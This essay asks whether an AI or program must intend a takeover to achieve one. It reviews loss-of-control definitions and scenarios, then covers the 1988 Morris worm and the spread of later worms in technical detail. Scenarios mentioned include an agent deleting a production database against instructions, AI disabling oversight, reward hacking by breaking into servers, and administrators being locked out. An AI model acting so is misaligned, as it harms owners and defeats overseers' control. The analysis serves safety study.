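# Does a system have to intend to take over in order to do so?

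## What counts as taking over, and what counts as intending to?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which automated systems come to control so much of an environment's resources or decisions that the people who ran it cannot readily regain control. The environment may be a computer network, a company's systems, an economy or the whole world. Writers on AI safety have mostly pictured a capable system that has some aim and acts to remove people from power because they stand in its way. A takeover might also resemble earlier events in computing, when small programs with no aims got into thousands of machines before anyone could stop them. Those programs caused a great deal of trouble, but it is much less clear whether anything like them could take over an environment and keep it.

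Leonard Dung argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that disempowering humanity would be useful for a large range of misaligned goals (goals that conflict with what developers or users meant the system to do), so AI systems with such goals will try to do it. If a system is capable of this and tries by 2100, the argument goes, humanity will lose its power. On this account, being capable and trying are together enough for a takeover. This doesn't show that trying is necessary, although many people would say that a takeover requires a system that intends one.

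The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, comes nearer to stating a requirement. It lists three factors that AI systems would need to escape human control in a severe way: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment that gives them access and opportunity. A propensity is what a system tends to do when it is free to, and it need not involve an intention. A car with a bent axle has a propensity to pull left, but nobody thinks it intends to. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a statement from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, Bengio names "a misaligned goal" instead of a propensity. Having a goal is more than having a propensity, but it is still less than intending to take over, since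 the goal might be to get a high mark on a test.

The claim is universal, so one counterexample would refute it. A counterexample would be an environment that an automated system came to hold without choosing any of its actions in order to hold it. Such a case would not show that these takeovers are likely, or that what happened to a university network could happen to a national economy. Intent might still make a takeover far easier to achieve and harder to undo. A lack of counterexamples would not prove the claim either, because even if every takeover so far had involved a system that sought control, that would be weak evidence about systems nobody has built yet.

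### Spreading, disrupting, holding and ruling

The counterexample also has to be a takeover, and much of what people offer as one is something smaller. A worm, for example, is a standalone program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. Once it has copied itself onto many machines, it has *spread*, but that describes only where it is. It might use a small share of each processor while the owners keep working and never notice.

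*Disrupting* an environment means stopping it from doing what people run it for. A single program can do this without spreading, for example by deleting an important database. *Holding* begins when people try to win the environment back and fail, or succeed only through enormous effort or loss. *Ruling* it requires the system's decisions to determine what the environment does next, such as which payments go through or where the ships go.

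A takeover begins when a system holds something, whether or not it also rules it. Stories about AI often combine the two, but they can occur separately. Brambles can hold a neglected field for decades without running anything. A pricing program could rule a small market by deciding what every shop in a town charges, but it doesn't hold that market if its owner can switch it off at any time.

The standard definitions of loss of control in AI safety are mostly about whether people can regain it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and adds that even the impossible cases would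 not always end in extinction or catastrophe. Neither definition requires the systems to govern. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a broader definition, under which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, and does not mention how hard it would be to regain control. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. If an agent operated out of control for an afternoon before engineers shut it down, the episode could meet the panel's definition but would fall well short of the Report's.

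### Degrees of loss, and kinds

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to put the various meanings of "loss of control" on one scale. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. Two measures place each scenario. Severity is how many people it affects and how badly; persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. Out of this came three degrees:

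- *Deviation* covers events that do some harm and are easy to contain. One example is a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing.
- *Bounded* loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually pull the systems offline.
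- *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main case.

The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, the inflation-adjusted value of a threshold the US government used in 2011 for national-level events. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict.

The scale is useful, but it handles worms poorly because Stix and colleagues used a single estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so the two always rise and fall together on their graph. A program that nobody manages to eradicate but that hardly bothers anyone is very persistent and not at all severe, and it doesn't fit naturally into any of the three degrees. The scale also measures what people lose, but not whether anything else gains. If an AI malfunction started a war that caused a nuclear winter and ended humanity, the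 result would be Strict loss of control, even though nobody would be in charge afterward. Intent isn't part of any of the degrees, either. Stix and colleagues allow that the trigger might be a "pure malfunction" with no misaligned goal behind it, and they expect such malfunctions to remain possible even if someone solved the problem of giving AI systems the right goals.

They left the slower loss of human power out of their study as too uncertain to score. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), takes up power directly, and starts from two senses of the word. Power *over* people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power *to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. From these he derives three ways for people to lose out:

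- *Domination* is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over the team, but with the players' consent and for their good, so the coach doesn't dominate them.
- *Incapacitation* undermines people's capacity to build decent lives, to get food and shelter and form social ties.
- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes.

Disenfranchisement is close to what ruling the world would mean for everyone else. Domination is odder than it looks, because on the account Bales begins with, the mere ability to control people is enough, whether or not anyone uses it. A system could then dominate people without ever having chosen to. (Bales goes on to study only the active kind.)

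Bales reserves the word "takeover" for cases where AI systems actively seize power, which makes the claim that takeover requires intent true, or nearly true, by definition. Whether it requires intent is an open question only if takeover is defined by who holds power and how hard that power is to get back. In two footnotes, Bales grants that many systems with narrow goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without aiming to, but he sets this possibility aside as needing its own paper.

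### Losing control when nobody gains it

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that one party can lose control without another gaining it. The paper defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably, or "setting and getting" goals for short. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because they could not win reliably. A farmer who has a large harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry, so having resources is not enough for control.

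On this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence. Judges aim for sound verdicts and can no longer reliably reach them, yet the programs that made the fakes are not running the courts. Bales points out that, conversely, someone can gain power *to* do things without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients can also do more than before. So evidence that an AI system has gained power or control is not by itself evidence that people have lost any, and vice versa.

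But this definition is broad. Chin and colleagues say that loss of control in their sense has long been possible and requires nothing like superintelligence. A flood or a strike could cause it. It is therefore fairly easy to show that *loss of control* does not require intent, but this does not settle whether *takeover* does, because in the swamped courtroom no system holds anything that the judges are trying to win back.

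The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a different distinction, between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by disabling the mechanisms people use to oversee them. In passive loss of control, broad adoption of AI leads people to rely too heavily on it for decisions or other important functions of society. The Report discusses severe scenarios only for the active kind. The three factors it lists as necessary, which include a harmful propensity, therefore apply only to that kind and do not show that loss of control always requires a badly disposed system.

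However, "active" does not mean "intentional". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a hazard analysis method from engineering, lists intentionality separately from active and passive. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) study what they call "unintentional" active loss of control, but they explain in a footnote that this means humans don't intend it. The systems they have in mind do seek power. They agree that a merely unpredictable AI system, with no goal behind its behaviour, could also escape control, but they leave that case out.

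### Four levels of purpose

"Intent" covers too much ground for a yes or no. Four cases are worth keeping apart, and ordinary life has examples of each.

A system with *no goal* contains no representation of a result to aim for. For example, two people go on holiday and set up automatic email replies, and each reply sets off the other until both mailboxes are full. A system with *a goal unrelated to control* picks actions for their results, but control isn't one of the results it aims for. A navigation app, for instance, looks for the quickest route and sends so many cars down a village lane that the residents can't get out of their drives.

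A child who takes the television remote to watch a cartoon, and would hand it over if the cartoon were already on, shows *control sought as a means*. A sibling who doesn't care what is on, but wants to be the one who chooses, shows *control sought for its own sake*. If intent to dominate means choosing actions because they bring control over the environment, both children have it, but the app and the emails don't.

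None of this requires a system to have an inner life. Chin and colleagues treat a company as wanting profit without assuming that it feels anything. They are willing to treat an AI system as setting goals on the same basis, if its behaviour is goal-directed enough.

In a brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the UN panel's experts say that greater competence tends to reduce the mistakes of a system that isn't goal-seeking, but can make matters worse when a system pursues a goal its users don't share. This seems right for a chatbot's wrong answers, but less obviously right for a computer worm, because a more skilfully written worm with no goal will spread further.

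The levels describe particular actions, and one system can move between them within an hour. This can happen during reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, like a pupil who gets full marks by finding the answer sheet. An AI agent that does this usually has a goal unrelated to control. But if it has to break into a server to get the answers, it is seeking control of that machine, for a few minutes, as a means to its goal. It would be a stretch to call that an intention to take over a company, let alone the world. A claim about intent therefore has to name the environment the system intends to control, because a system might intend to control one server and end up controlling every server on the network through an accident of how it is wired.

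### Whose intent, and how much of it

A person can intend a takeover and build a program that intends nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for people who design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, whether out of malice or because they think reducing human control is good. If somebody wrote a simple worm to take over a network and it worked, that would refute the claim that the *system* must intend the takeover, but not the looser claim that *somebody* must, since the worm's author did. Refuting both claims takes a case in which neither the system nor its maker sought control, even if the maker was careless. Conversely, developers can want a helpful assistant and end up training a system that grabs resources.

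The remaining distinction, drawn by lawyers and philosophers, is between intending a result and merely expecting it. Suppose the owner of a bar turns up the music to draw a crowd, knowing that the couple upstairs won't sleep. Another owner turns it up so that the couple will move out and free up the flat. The couple loses sleep in both cases, but only the second owner intends it. Roughly, a result is intended if the plan fails without it. If the couple bought good earplugs and slept through the noise, the first owner could still draw a crowd, but the second owner's plan would fail.

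By that test, an AI agent that is assigned to free disk space, predicts that its deletions will lock the administrators out, and goes ahead anyway has foreseen their exclusion without intending it. The test may be too lenient for assigning blame. But if every foreseen side effect counted as intended, almost any takeover by a system able to predict one would be intended, and the claim would again be true by definition.

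Recklessness is weaker still. It means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. A worm that has no model of the network it runs through cannot be reckless, because recklessness requires some grasp of the risk, but its author can be. In the case of the 1988 Internet worm, a court had to consider the difference between intending to enter other people's machines and intending to damage them.

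## What did the 1988 Internet worm do, and what was it meant to do?

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the worm and released it on the evening of 2 November 1988. The Internet then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly for research at universities, companies and government laboratories. By the next morning some of those computers were so busy running copies of the worm that they could do nothing else. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* calls it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

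Several groups analyzed the program within days, so people know much more about how it worked than about why Morris wrote it. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, compared three reconstructions of the code at Purdue University. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, describe the work of a team at MIT and call the program a virus, but "worm" fits better because it could run without attaching itself to another program.

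### How it got from one machine to the next

The worm ran only on Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers, and only if they used a Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Every copy went through roughly the same cycle.

The worm began by collecting the names and addresses of other machines. Most of these came from ordinary configuration files, such as the list of machines the local one trusted or the files where users set their mail forwarding. It attacked gateways (machines that join one network to another) before other machines. It also shuffled its lists, so two copies on the same machine would usually try different targets.

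The worm tried several ways into a machine and stopped at the first one that worked. Many sites had left on a debugging feature in the standard mail program that let a message carry commands for the receiving machine to run. A service called finger, which people used to look up other users, mishandled long requests, so a request of the right length and content could make it run the sender's instructions. Many machines also let users of certain other machines log in without a password. Finally, the worm guessed passwords, trying the account name, the user's own names, a built-in list of 432 words and then the machine's spelling dictionary. Spafford (1991) reports in *The Internet Worm Incident* that this quickly broke more than half of the passwords at some sites.

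The worm first sent a 99-line program to a new machine, which connected back to the attacking machine and fetched the rest. It fetched two versions of the main program, each for a different type of computer, and tried them in turn. On other types of computer neither version would run, but the attempt still used processor time. If one did run, it read itself into memory, deleted its files and took the name of an ordinary Unix command interpreter, so that a list of running programs looked normal. Every few minutes it started a new process and ended the old one, so no single process ran long enough to attract attention.

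The new copy then checked whether another copy was already running, searched for more machines, and repeated the cycle. After 12 hours it cleared its record of the machines it had infected, and could then attack them again.

### One time in seven

The check was meant to keep the worm to one copy per machine. A new copy tried to contact a resident copy through a fixed local connection. If it got an answer, the two exchanged random numbers, and whether the sum was odd or even determined which of them marked itself to quit. If this had always worked, each machine would have kept only one copy, however many arrived.

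An administrator could have defeated this check with a harmless program that imitated the resident copy, giving the right answers on that connection and making new copies quit. So Morris gave each new copy a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check. A copy that skipped it never took part in the thinning-out again.

If 70 more copies arrive at a machine that already has one, and each has a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check, then on average 70 × 1/7 = 10 of them stay, and the machine ends up running about 11 copies. About three times in four, the number of extra copies will be between 7 and 13. The chance that none of the 70 stay is (6/7)<sup>70</sup>, or about 1 in 50,000. After only five arrivals, the machine is more likely than not to have an extra copy.

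Seventy is a modest number. According to Spafford's timeline, one machine in the physics department at the University of Chicago logged over 225 attempts through finger alone between midnight and 7.30 am. Many of these may have failed, but if all had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule would have left about 32 extra copies.

Even that would be an underestimate, because the copies that did make the check often failed to quit. Eichin and Rochlis found that when several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, only one could become the resident, and the others were exempt from every later check. On a slow machine the exchange of numbers could time out, and the new copy would carry on as if nothing had answered. The check therefore worked worst on machines already slowed by several copies. A copy that lost the draw also went on guessing passwords for some time before it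 quit. A machine with ten copies also sent out more attacks than a machine with one, so more copies reached neighbouring machines.

It is uncertain how much of the overload the one-in-seven rule caused. In 1988 Spafford listed it as one of several contributing factors, but in a later paper he called it probably the main cause. Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the timing faults.

Some of Morris's mistakes limited the worm's spread. A routine for attacking machines on the local network stopped as soon as it detected that the network was local. The finger attack worked only on VAX machines, although the same fault existed on Suns. When Spafford asked three graduate students to write a Sun version, they wrote one in under three hours.

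### The night of 2 November and the days after

Mail logs at Cornell show that somebody was testing the attack on the mail program from 19 October. According to Eichin and Rochlis, the logs show the worm starting at about 5.02 pm Eastern time on 2 November and infecting a second Cornell machine by 5.04. This may have been a last test. In Spafford's timeline, the worm reached a public-access machine at MIT at about 6 pm, which may have been the real launch.

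The worm reached Stanford by 9 pm, Berkeley soon after 10 and the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory before midnight. It infected a gateway at the University of Utah at 11.49 pm. Over the next hour the gateway's load, a measure of how many processes are waiting to run, rose to 100. At night it would normally be under 10. The load on Princeton's main computer reached 68, and the machine crashed.

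At 2.38 am on 3 November, a Berkeley researcher posted a message to a mailing list that began, "We are under attack." Around then, Morris phoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3.34 am Sudduth posted an anonymous warning with three steps for stopping the worm. It did almost no good, because it took more than a day to get through. Many sites had turned off their mail because the worm came by mail, including some that relayed messages for other sites. Eichin and Rochlis think this was a serious mistake, because the worm had other ways in and the fixes were being sent by mail.

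Just before 6 am, Keith Bostic, a programmer at Berkeley, sent out a repair for the mail program. He also advised renaming the compiler and the linker, the tools that turn source code into a program that can run. The worm needed both to set itself up on a new machine and looked for them only under their usual names. But that afternoon, staff at Purdue found that machines with the repaired mail program had been infected again, because the worm was now coming in through finger.

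By Thursday evening the Purdue staff had a simpler defense, which was to create a directory with the same name as the worm's program file. The worm could not overwrite a directory. Bostic sent out repairs for both faults the same evening, but they arrived damaged at first and many sites didn't get them until Friday. Disconnecting a site from the network also worked, but it kept news of the repairs from reaching the site. Changing weak passwords helped once the other holes were closed.

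The MIT team had fully reconstructed the code by 5 am on Friday. Later that morning, the military network reopened the mail links to the research network that it had shut the day before. By Tuesday, 8 November, traffic was nearly back to normal. Monitors still picked up occasional attempts from stray copies of the worm until early December, and some sites stayed disconnected for more than three weeks because they did not trust their systems.

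### How many machines, and at what cost?

The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines came from a television interview at MIT on the Thursday night. Staff there said that the Internet had 60,000 computers and guessed that the worm had infected 10 per cent of MIT's own 2,000. Reporters applied that percentage to the whole Internet. Some explained how they got the number, but others just reported that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10 per cent "a pure guess", though it seemed reasonable at the time.

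Other estimates are lower. Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who helped fight the worm, surveyed the network and found about 2,000 infected machines within the first 15 hours. Spafford wrote that the worm affected less than 5 per cent of machines, which would be fewer than 3,000. So the famous estimate is probably two or three times too high.

Estimates of the cost are even vaguer. The court that heard Morris's appeal put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and $53,000 per site. Multiplying that by the number of infected machines wouldn't give a total, since one site might have had a single infected machine and another hundreds. Stoll estimated the total at between $100,000 and $10 million. People lost working time, both their own and their computers', but the worm didn't destroy any data.

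### What was Morris trying to do?

Spafford concluded from the code that Morris deliberately designed the worm to infect as many machines as possible and to be hard to track and stop. It contained nothing to damage the systems it ran on or to halt its own spread. Starting it took a complicated set of instructions, so it is unlikely that anyone launched it by accident.

It is harder to say why he wanted a program like that. One popular account is that Morris was trying to measure the Internet. The code provides slight evidence for this, because it was supposed to send a single byte to a particular machine at Berkeley about once in every 15 infections. The byte meant nothing, but a program on that machine could have recorded where each one came from. Multiplying the number of messages by 15 would have given a rough count of infections, though not of machines once some were being infected repeatedly.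 But Morris made a mistake in that part of the code, so it never sent anything, and nobody found a program at Berkeley waiting to receive the messages. Spafford thought the code might have been a ruse to throw suspicion on the people at Berkeley.

The other common account is that Morris wanted to expose weaknesses in security. Writing before the trial, Spafford found it puzzling that people offered this as a defence, since Morris had made no public statement about his motives. In the earlier paper, Spafford also repeats a second-hand report that Morris had told staff at Carnegie Mellon University about the finger fault more than a year before. If that is true, Morris did care about such faults, but he also knew of a much quieter way to report them. The effort he put into hiding the worm doesn't fit very well with a public demonstration. A friend of his later said that he had only wanted to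 see whether it could be done. Morris could easily have had all of these motives at once.

A commission set up by Cornell reported in February 1989. According to Spafford's summary, it named Morris as the worm's author and called his actions unethical and contrary to the standards of the computing profession. It also found that, given his past experience, he should have known they were wrong. It recommended a punishment that would not ruin his career, and the university suspended him for at least a year. These judgements concern Morris's conduct and do not establish that he wanted to bring the network to a halt.

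The program itself mostly suggests that Morris did not mean to clog the Internet. If he had wanted to, he had no reason to write a check for duplicate copies, even one that worked badly. Spafford took the check as a sign that Morris didn't understand how his program would spread, rather than that he didn't care. But Spafford did not rule out that intent, and mentions that the commission had found comments in Morris's code that hinted at something more sinister.

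The overload also hurt the plan, whereas a plan depends on its intended results. Morris had worked hard to hide the worm, but it slowed machines down so badly that people noticed. For this reason, Eichin and Rochlis call the faults in the check critical to the worm's "ultimate 'failure'". Morris most likely intended the spread but not the overload.

### Did the law require him to intend the damage?

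A federal jury made Morris the first person convicted of a felony under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The judge gave him three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, and the central question was whether the word "intentionally" in the law applied only to accessing computers without authorization or also to causing damage.

The law applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and by doing so damages information or prevents authorised people from using the machines, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that "intentionally" covered the harm as well as the access, so the government had to prove that he had meant to prevent people from using their computers. The government argued that the word covered only the access.

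In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals court sided with the government. A comma separated "intentionally accesses" from the part about damage, and other parts of the same law repeated the required state of mind wherever Congress wanted it to apply again. The judges also considered that Congress had replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in a neighbouring provision in 1986 because it didn't want to punish people who entered someone else's computer by mistake. That concern was about access, and the judges saw no sign that Congress meant to excuse people who broke in on purpose and then did damage by accident. Morris pointed to a Senate report that said the new offence was aimed at those who intentionally alter, damage or destroy data, but the court found the history of the wording more convincing.

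Morris also argued that he was not an outsider. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, so at worst he had gone beyond the access he was allowed. The court rejected this too, because he had misused the mail program and finger to get into machines where he had no account, and his worm had guessed other people's passwords.

The government therefore had to prove that Morris intended to gain access, but not that he intended to cause the loss, so the judges did not have to decide whether the loss was an accident. In 1996, Congress amended the statute to specify the required state of mind in more of its provisions.

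Courts have good reasons to hold people responsible for harm they didn't intend, but those reasons have little to do with what a program needs to take something over. The distinction between access and loss is still useful here, because Morris intended the access, while the disruption that followed probably didn't require anyone's intent.

### How close did it come to a takeover?

The worm spread widely and disrupted a good part of the American research community for a day or two, but it is more doubtful that it ever held anything. The best example is probably the MIT Statistics Center, where it got into every machine. On the Thursday morning the staff could not get rid of it because their machines kept reinfecting each other, so the worm arguably held that department for a short time.

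The worm also did little to keep people out. It almost never gained administrator privileges, and it used the passwords it guessed only to reach more machines. An administrator could always unplug the network cable and restart the computer, which removed the worm until another copy arrived. The worm did not control what any site did with its machines.

The program had no goal either, at least in the sense that matters here, because it didn't choose its actions by predicting their results. It tried its break-in routes in a fixed order, and nothing in its code represented a network under its control. When administrators renamed the compiler, the worm kept calling it by the old name. It did keep a list of the machines it had infected and stopped trying once a break-in had worked, so it could be said to aim at infection in the way that a thermostat aims at 20 degrees.

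The 1988 worm overran the Internet without anyone meaning it to, but it is a poor counterexample to the claim that takeover requires intent. First, the network's owners regained control within days, so there was no takeover. Second, Morris designed the worm to spread. He wrote the code that searched for new machines, broke into them and disguised the worm. He added the one-in-seven rule, which probably did much of the damage, to make the worm harder for administrators to remove. He may not have wanted to run anybody's computer, but he wanted his program to get onto as many of them as it could and stay there. Morris, though not the worm itself, was therefore seeking at least a modest kind of control.

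The case shows only that serious disruption across a large network doesn't require a program that aims at disruption, and probably doesn't require a programmer who does. An earlier episode comes closer to involving no hostile intent. Between 1979 and 1981, researchers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto built worms to do useful work across a network. They didn't use them to break into anything, yet, as Spafford notes, some of the worms "did 'get away' during the tests". The researchers had still designed the programs to move from machine to machine, though they hadn't planned on losing track of them.

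The quick recovery does not show that a program needs a goal to hold on to a network. The worm could infect only two types of computer, and Ohio State University escaped entirely because the machines the worm could find there were of other types. Spafford could think of several dozen people who could have written a more virulent version with fewer mistakes, and that version would not have needed a goal either. The simplest improvement would have been a working check for duplicates. With one copy per machine, the worm would have sent out fewer attacks, but most computers would have run at close to their usual speed, and administrators would have had much less reason to look for it.

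## How far can a program spread if it has no goal?

A worm that tries network addresses at random can reach nearly every vulnerable machine on the Internet without any information about where they are. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) uses a short equation to calculate how quickly this happens and to explain the spread of Code Red, a worm that infected hundreds of thousands of Microsoft web servers in a single day in July 2001. The same equation describes an epidemic in which each person is equally likely to infect any other.

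### The growth equation

An Internet address was then one of 2<sup>32</sup> possible numbers, or about 4.3 billion. Suppose that N of the machines at those addresses have the flaw that the worm exploits, and that each infected machine tries s addresses a second. Each try finds a vulnerable machine with probability N/2<sup>32</sup>. At the start, when almost none of those machines has the worm yet, each infected machine infects others at the rate

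b = s × N / 2<sup>32</sup>

As the worm spreads, it wastes more of its tries on machines that already have it. If I machines have the worm, only a fraction 1 − I/N of the vulnerable machines is left to infect. All I machines are scanning at once, so the number of infected machines grows at the rate

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

While I is small, the bracket is close to 1, and the number of infected machines doubles in a time of 0.69/b. Growth slows as the worm runs out of new machines to infect, so a graph of infections over time is S-shaped.

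Code Red had about 360,000 vulnerable machines to infect. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides about a later worm, each infected machine tried about 6 addresses a second. About one try in 12,000 would succeed, so an infected machine would take about 33 minutes to find a new one. That makes b about 1.8 new infections an hour per infected machine, and the number of infected machines would at first double about every 23 minutes. Starting from a single machine, the worm would reach half of the vulnerable machines in about seven hours and 99 per cent of them two and a half hours later.

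This assumes that nobody removes the worm. If owners clean infected machines at a rate g, a machine stays infected for 1/g on average, and the equation becomes

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − gI

Early in the outbreak, each infected machine infects b others an hour for an average of 1/g hours, so the reproduction number is b/g. If owners take ten hours on average to clean a machine, the reproduction number is about 18, and the worm spreads almost as fast as if nobody were cleaning. If they take 20 minutes, it is about 0.6, and the outbreak dies out because each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average. The threshold is 33 minutes, the average time an infected machine takes to infect another.

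The second equation also assumes that a cleaned machine can be infected again. This was true of Code Red, because restarting a computer removed the worm but left the flaw in place. With a reproduction number of 18, infections and cleanings would balance when about 94 per cent of the vulnerable machines were infected. Patching a machine repairs the flaw and so permanently removes the machine from N. But to stop this outbreak by patching alone, owners would have to patch about 94 per cent of the vulnerable machines.

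No term in these equations stands for what the worm or its author wants. The scan rate depends on the program and the network connection, N on how many people run the faulty software, and g mostly on the owners. Intent affects the spread only by changing one of these numbers. An author who wants to infect more machines might write a faster scanner or hide the worm so that owners take longer to find it. But two worms with the same b, g and N will spread equally fast, even if one is a weapon and the other is a student's mistake.

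Two versions of the Code Red worm show how little a program's purpose matters to its spread. In the first, every copy started its random number generator from the same value. Every infected machine therefore tried the same addresses in the same order, and mostly reached machines that already had the worm or couldn't catch it. That version spread slowly and did little damage. On 19 July a nearly identical version appeared in which each copy started from a different value. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, reports more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours.

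### Three outbreaks compared with the equation

Researchers measured Code Red and two later worms, Slammer and Witty, in enough detail to compare them with the equation.

| | Code Red (July 2001) | Slammer (January 2003) | Witty (March 2004) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | about 359,000 | at least 75,000 | about 12,000 |
| Scans per second from each machine | about 6 | about 4,000 | about 970 at the peak |
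| Doubling time from the equation | 23 minutes | 10 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Time to infect most vulnerable machines | under 14 hours | under 10 minutes | about 45 minutes |

Most of the measurements came from "network telescopes", large blocks of internet addresses with almost no machines using them. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact those addresses, so most of the traffic they receive comes from worms and other attacks. The telescope that Moore and his coauthors used for Code Red covered about one in every 256 internet addresses.

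Their data gave a growth rate of 1.6 an hour for Code Red, while Staniford and colleagues got 1.8 from traffic reaching a single organisation. The worm began spreading at about 10:00 Universal Time, and the fit by Staniford's group puts the halfway point just before 17:00. This interval is close to the seven hours the equation gives for a single starting machine.

However, the match is weaker than it looks. Moore and colleagues observed about 11 probes a second from each infected machine. At that rate, the equation gives a doubling time of under 13 minutes, which is much too short, possibly because computers repeat a connection request when nothing answers, so several probes may have gone to the same address. This case therefore supports the S-shaped curve better than it supports the formula for b.

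Slammer is a better test. It attacked Microsoft's database software and fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes. Code Red had to open a connection and wait for a reply, but a machine infected with Slammer could send copies as fast as its network link allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated about 4,000 scans a second from each machine early on and recorded roughly 75,000 infected addresses in the first half-hour. With those figures, the equation gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports 8.5 seconds. The two would agree if there had been about 88,000 vulnerable machines, which is quite possible because the researchers regarded 75,000 as a minimum.

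(The first of these Slammer papers also gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes. That doesn't fit the growth rates from July, which imply 23 to 26 minutes.)

Slammer carried no payload, meaning its only instructions were to copy itself. The traffic it generated by spreading was enough to overload networks and crash routers. Airlines cancelled flights, part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, and so did the data-entry terminals for emergency calls in Bellevue, Washington. SpaceDaily reported that the analysis "revealed no intent to harm its infected hosts", and quoted Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, as saying that a slightly larger version could have erased their hard drives. Nobody knows what Slammer's author hoped to achieve.

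The Witty worm had a destructive payload. It infected firewall products from Internet Security Systems, one day after the company announced the flaw that the worm exploited. An infected machine sent out 20,000 copies of the worm, overwrote a random piece of its own hard disk and repeated the cycle until it crashed. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimated that the worm infected at most 12,000 machines.

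Random scanning spreads a worm slowly at first when so few machines are vulnerable, but the Witty worm infected 110 machines within ten seconds. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) found that 110 early infections were at a single US military site, and concluded that the worm's author had probably given it a list of addresses there.

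After 30 seconds, Witty was on 160 machines. From that point, the equation predicts that it would infect 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines in about 40 minutes, and the outbreak peaked after about 45. Starting from one machine would have taken about half an hour longer, so that is how much time the author's planning saved. The rest of the spread came from random scanning.

### Makers who meant no harm

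The equations don't include the maker's purpose, so a program written for a good reason should be able to spread out of control as easily as a malicious one. This has happened several times.

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes programs that ran in several parts, each on a different machine, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The centre's local network had over 100 computers, many of them idle at night. The parts of a worm exchanged messages, and if one disappeared, the others found an idle machine to replace it. To load onto a machine, the worm had to check that it was idle and then send a request for it to restart and load the program over the network. It could not force its way in. Shoch and Hupp left out any code for writing to a local disk, so that their colleagues needn't worry about their files. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the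 building, another made wake-up calls by telephone, and a third tested the network connections between as many as 120 machines.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines, and in the morning they found dozens of computers that had apparently crashed. If someone restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had been corrupted while moving between machines, so that it no longer started properly. The worm was supposed to keep a certain number of parts running, but each new part crashed immediately, so it kept looking for more machines. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, where nobody could switch them off. The researchers had built in an emergency stop, a message that told every part of every worm to quit. This stopped the worm, but 100 crashed machines remained around the building.

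The program's target was only a few machines, and the researchers did not intend it to reach 100. It spread that far because it kept failing to meet its target.

Christmas Tree EXEC, from December 1987, was a greeting card that a student in West Germany wrote, reportedly for his friends. When someone ran the program, it displayed a Christmas tree made of text characters while it looked up that person's correspondents and mailed each of them a copy. It wasn't strictly a worm, because it couldn't spread unless people ran it. Nearly every copy went to somebody who used the same kind of system and often knew the sender, so the program didn't have to search billions of addresses. The copies brought down BITNET, a network linking universities, and IBM's worldwide internal network.

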